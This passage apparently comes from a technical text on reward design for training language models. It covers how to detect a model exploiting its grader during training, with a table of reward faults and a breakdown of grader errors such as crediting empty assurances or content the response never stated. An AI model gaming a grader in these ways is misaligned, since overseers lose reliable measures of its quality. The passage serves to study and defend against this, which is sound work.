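Between rounds, automatic checks can show when to stop a training run. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades responses every 20 steps with both the training grader and a stronger model from another family. A growing gap between their scores suggests that the model is exploiting the grader. The paper's remedy is to leave out some criteria at random during training. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no second grader, which is how close the model's ordinary responses are to the ones it writes when given the rubric. In all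 four of their main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the stronger judges' score. The training reward could not show when to stop, since it was highest at or near the end of every run.

These checks only detect problems in grading the existing signals. If the reward leaves out something people care about, a stronger grader with the same criteria will leave it out too, so people still have to make the overall comparisons.

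### Faults that new weights can't mend

No refit can make a reward prefer the more accurate of two responses if nothing in the sum measures accuracy. Step 4 of the loop helps to tell this fault from the others:

| What people find in fresh responses | Likely fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The signal is right about the responses, but there is now too much of that quality | Weight too high, or no limit on the signal | Refit, or add a cap |
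| The score rose, but people don't see the quality | The model exploits the grader | Repair or replace the grader |
| Every signal is right, but people prefer the old model | Missing signal | Add one, then refit |
| One good quality hides a serious failure in another | A plain sum is the wrong form | Transform, constraint or condition |
| Responses are good for one type of prompt and bad for another | Shared weights, or prompts assigned to the wrong type | Separate weights, or a better classifier |
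| Raters disagree with each other | A conflict of values | A decision about policy |

Lowering the weight on an exploited grader reduces the reward for fooling it, but also the reward for the quality it is meant to measure. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes graders that give high marks for empty assurances and generic safety advice even when the required content is missing. With a lower weight, a chatbot would write fewer empty warnings, but it would also be rewarded less for useful ones. MetaRubric's method therefore rewrites the criteria during training as well as changing the weights on groups of them. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training starts, which takes less work if the team can find the faults that early.

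Many grader errors have simple causes. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases in which the grader gave credit that the stronger judges unanimously refused. In 36%, the criterion had several requirements and the response met only some. In 35%, the grader gave credit for something the response never stated. In the other 29%, the response was merely on the right topic or mentioned a related idea. The proportions were nearly the same for the weak and the strong grader, though the weak one made about seven times as many errors. Splitting a compound criterion into separate rule checks should help with the first kind of error, but it adds weights to fit.
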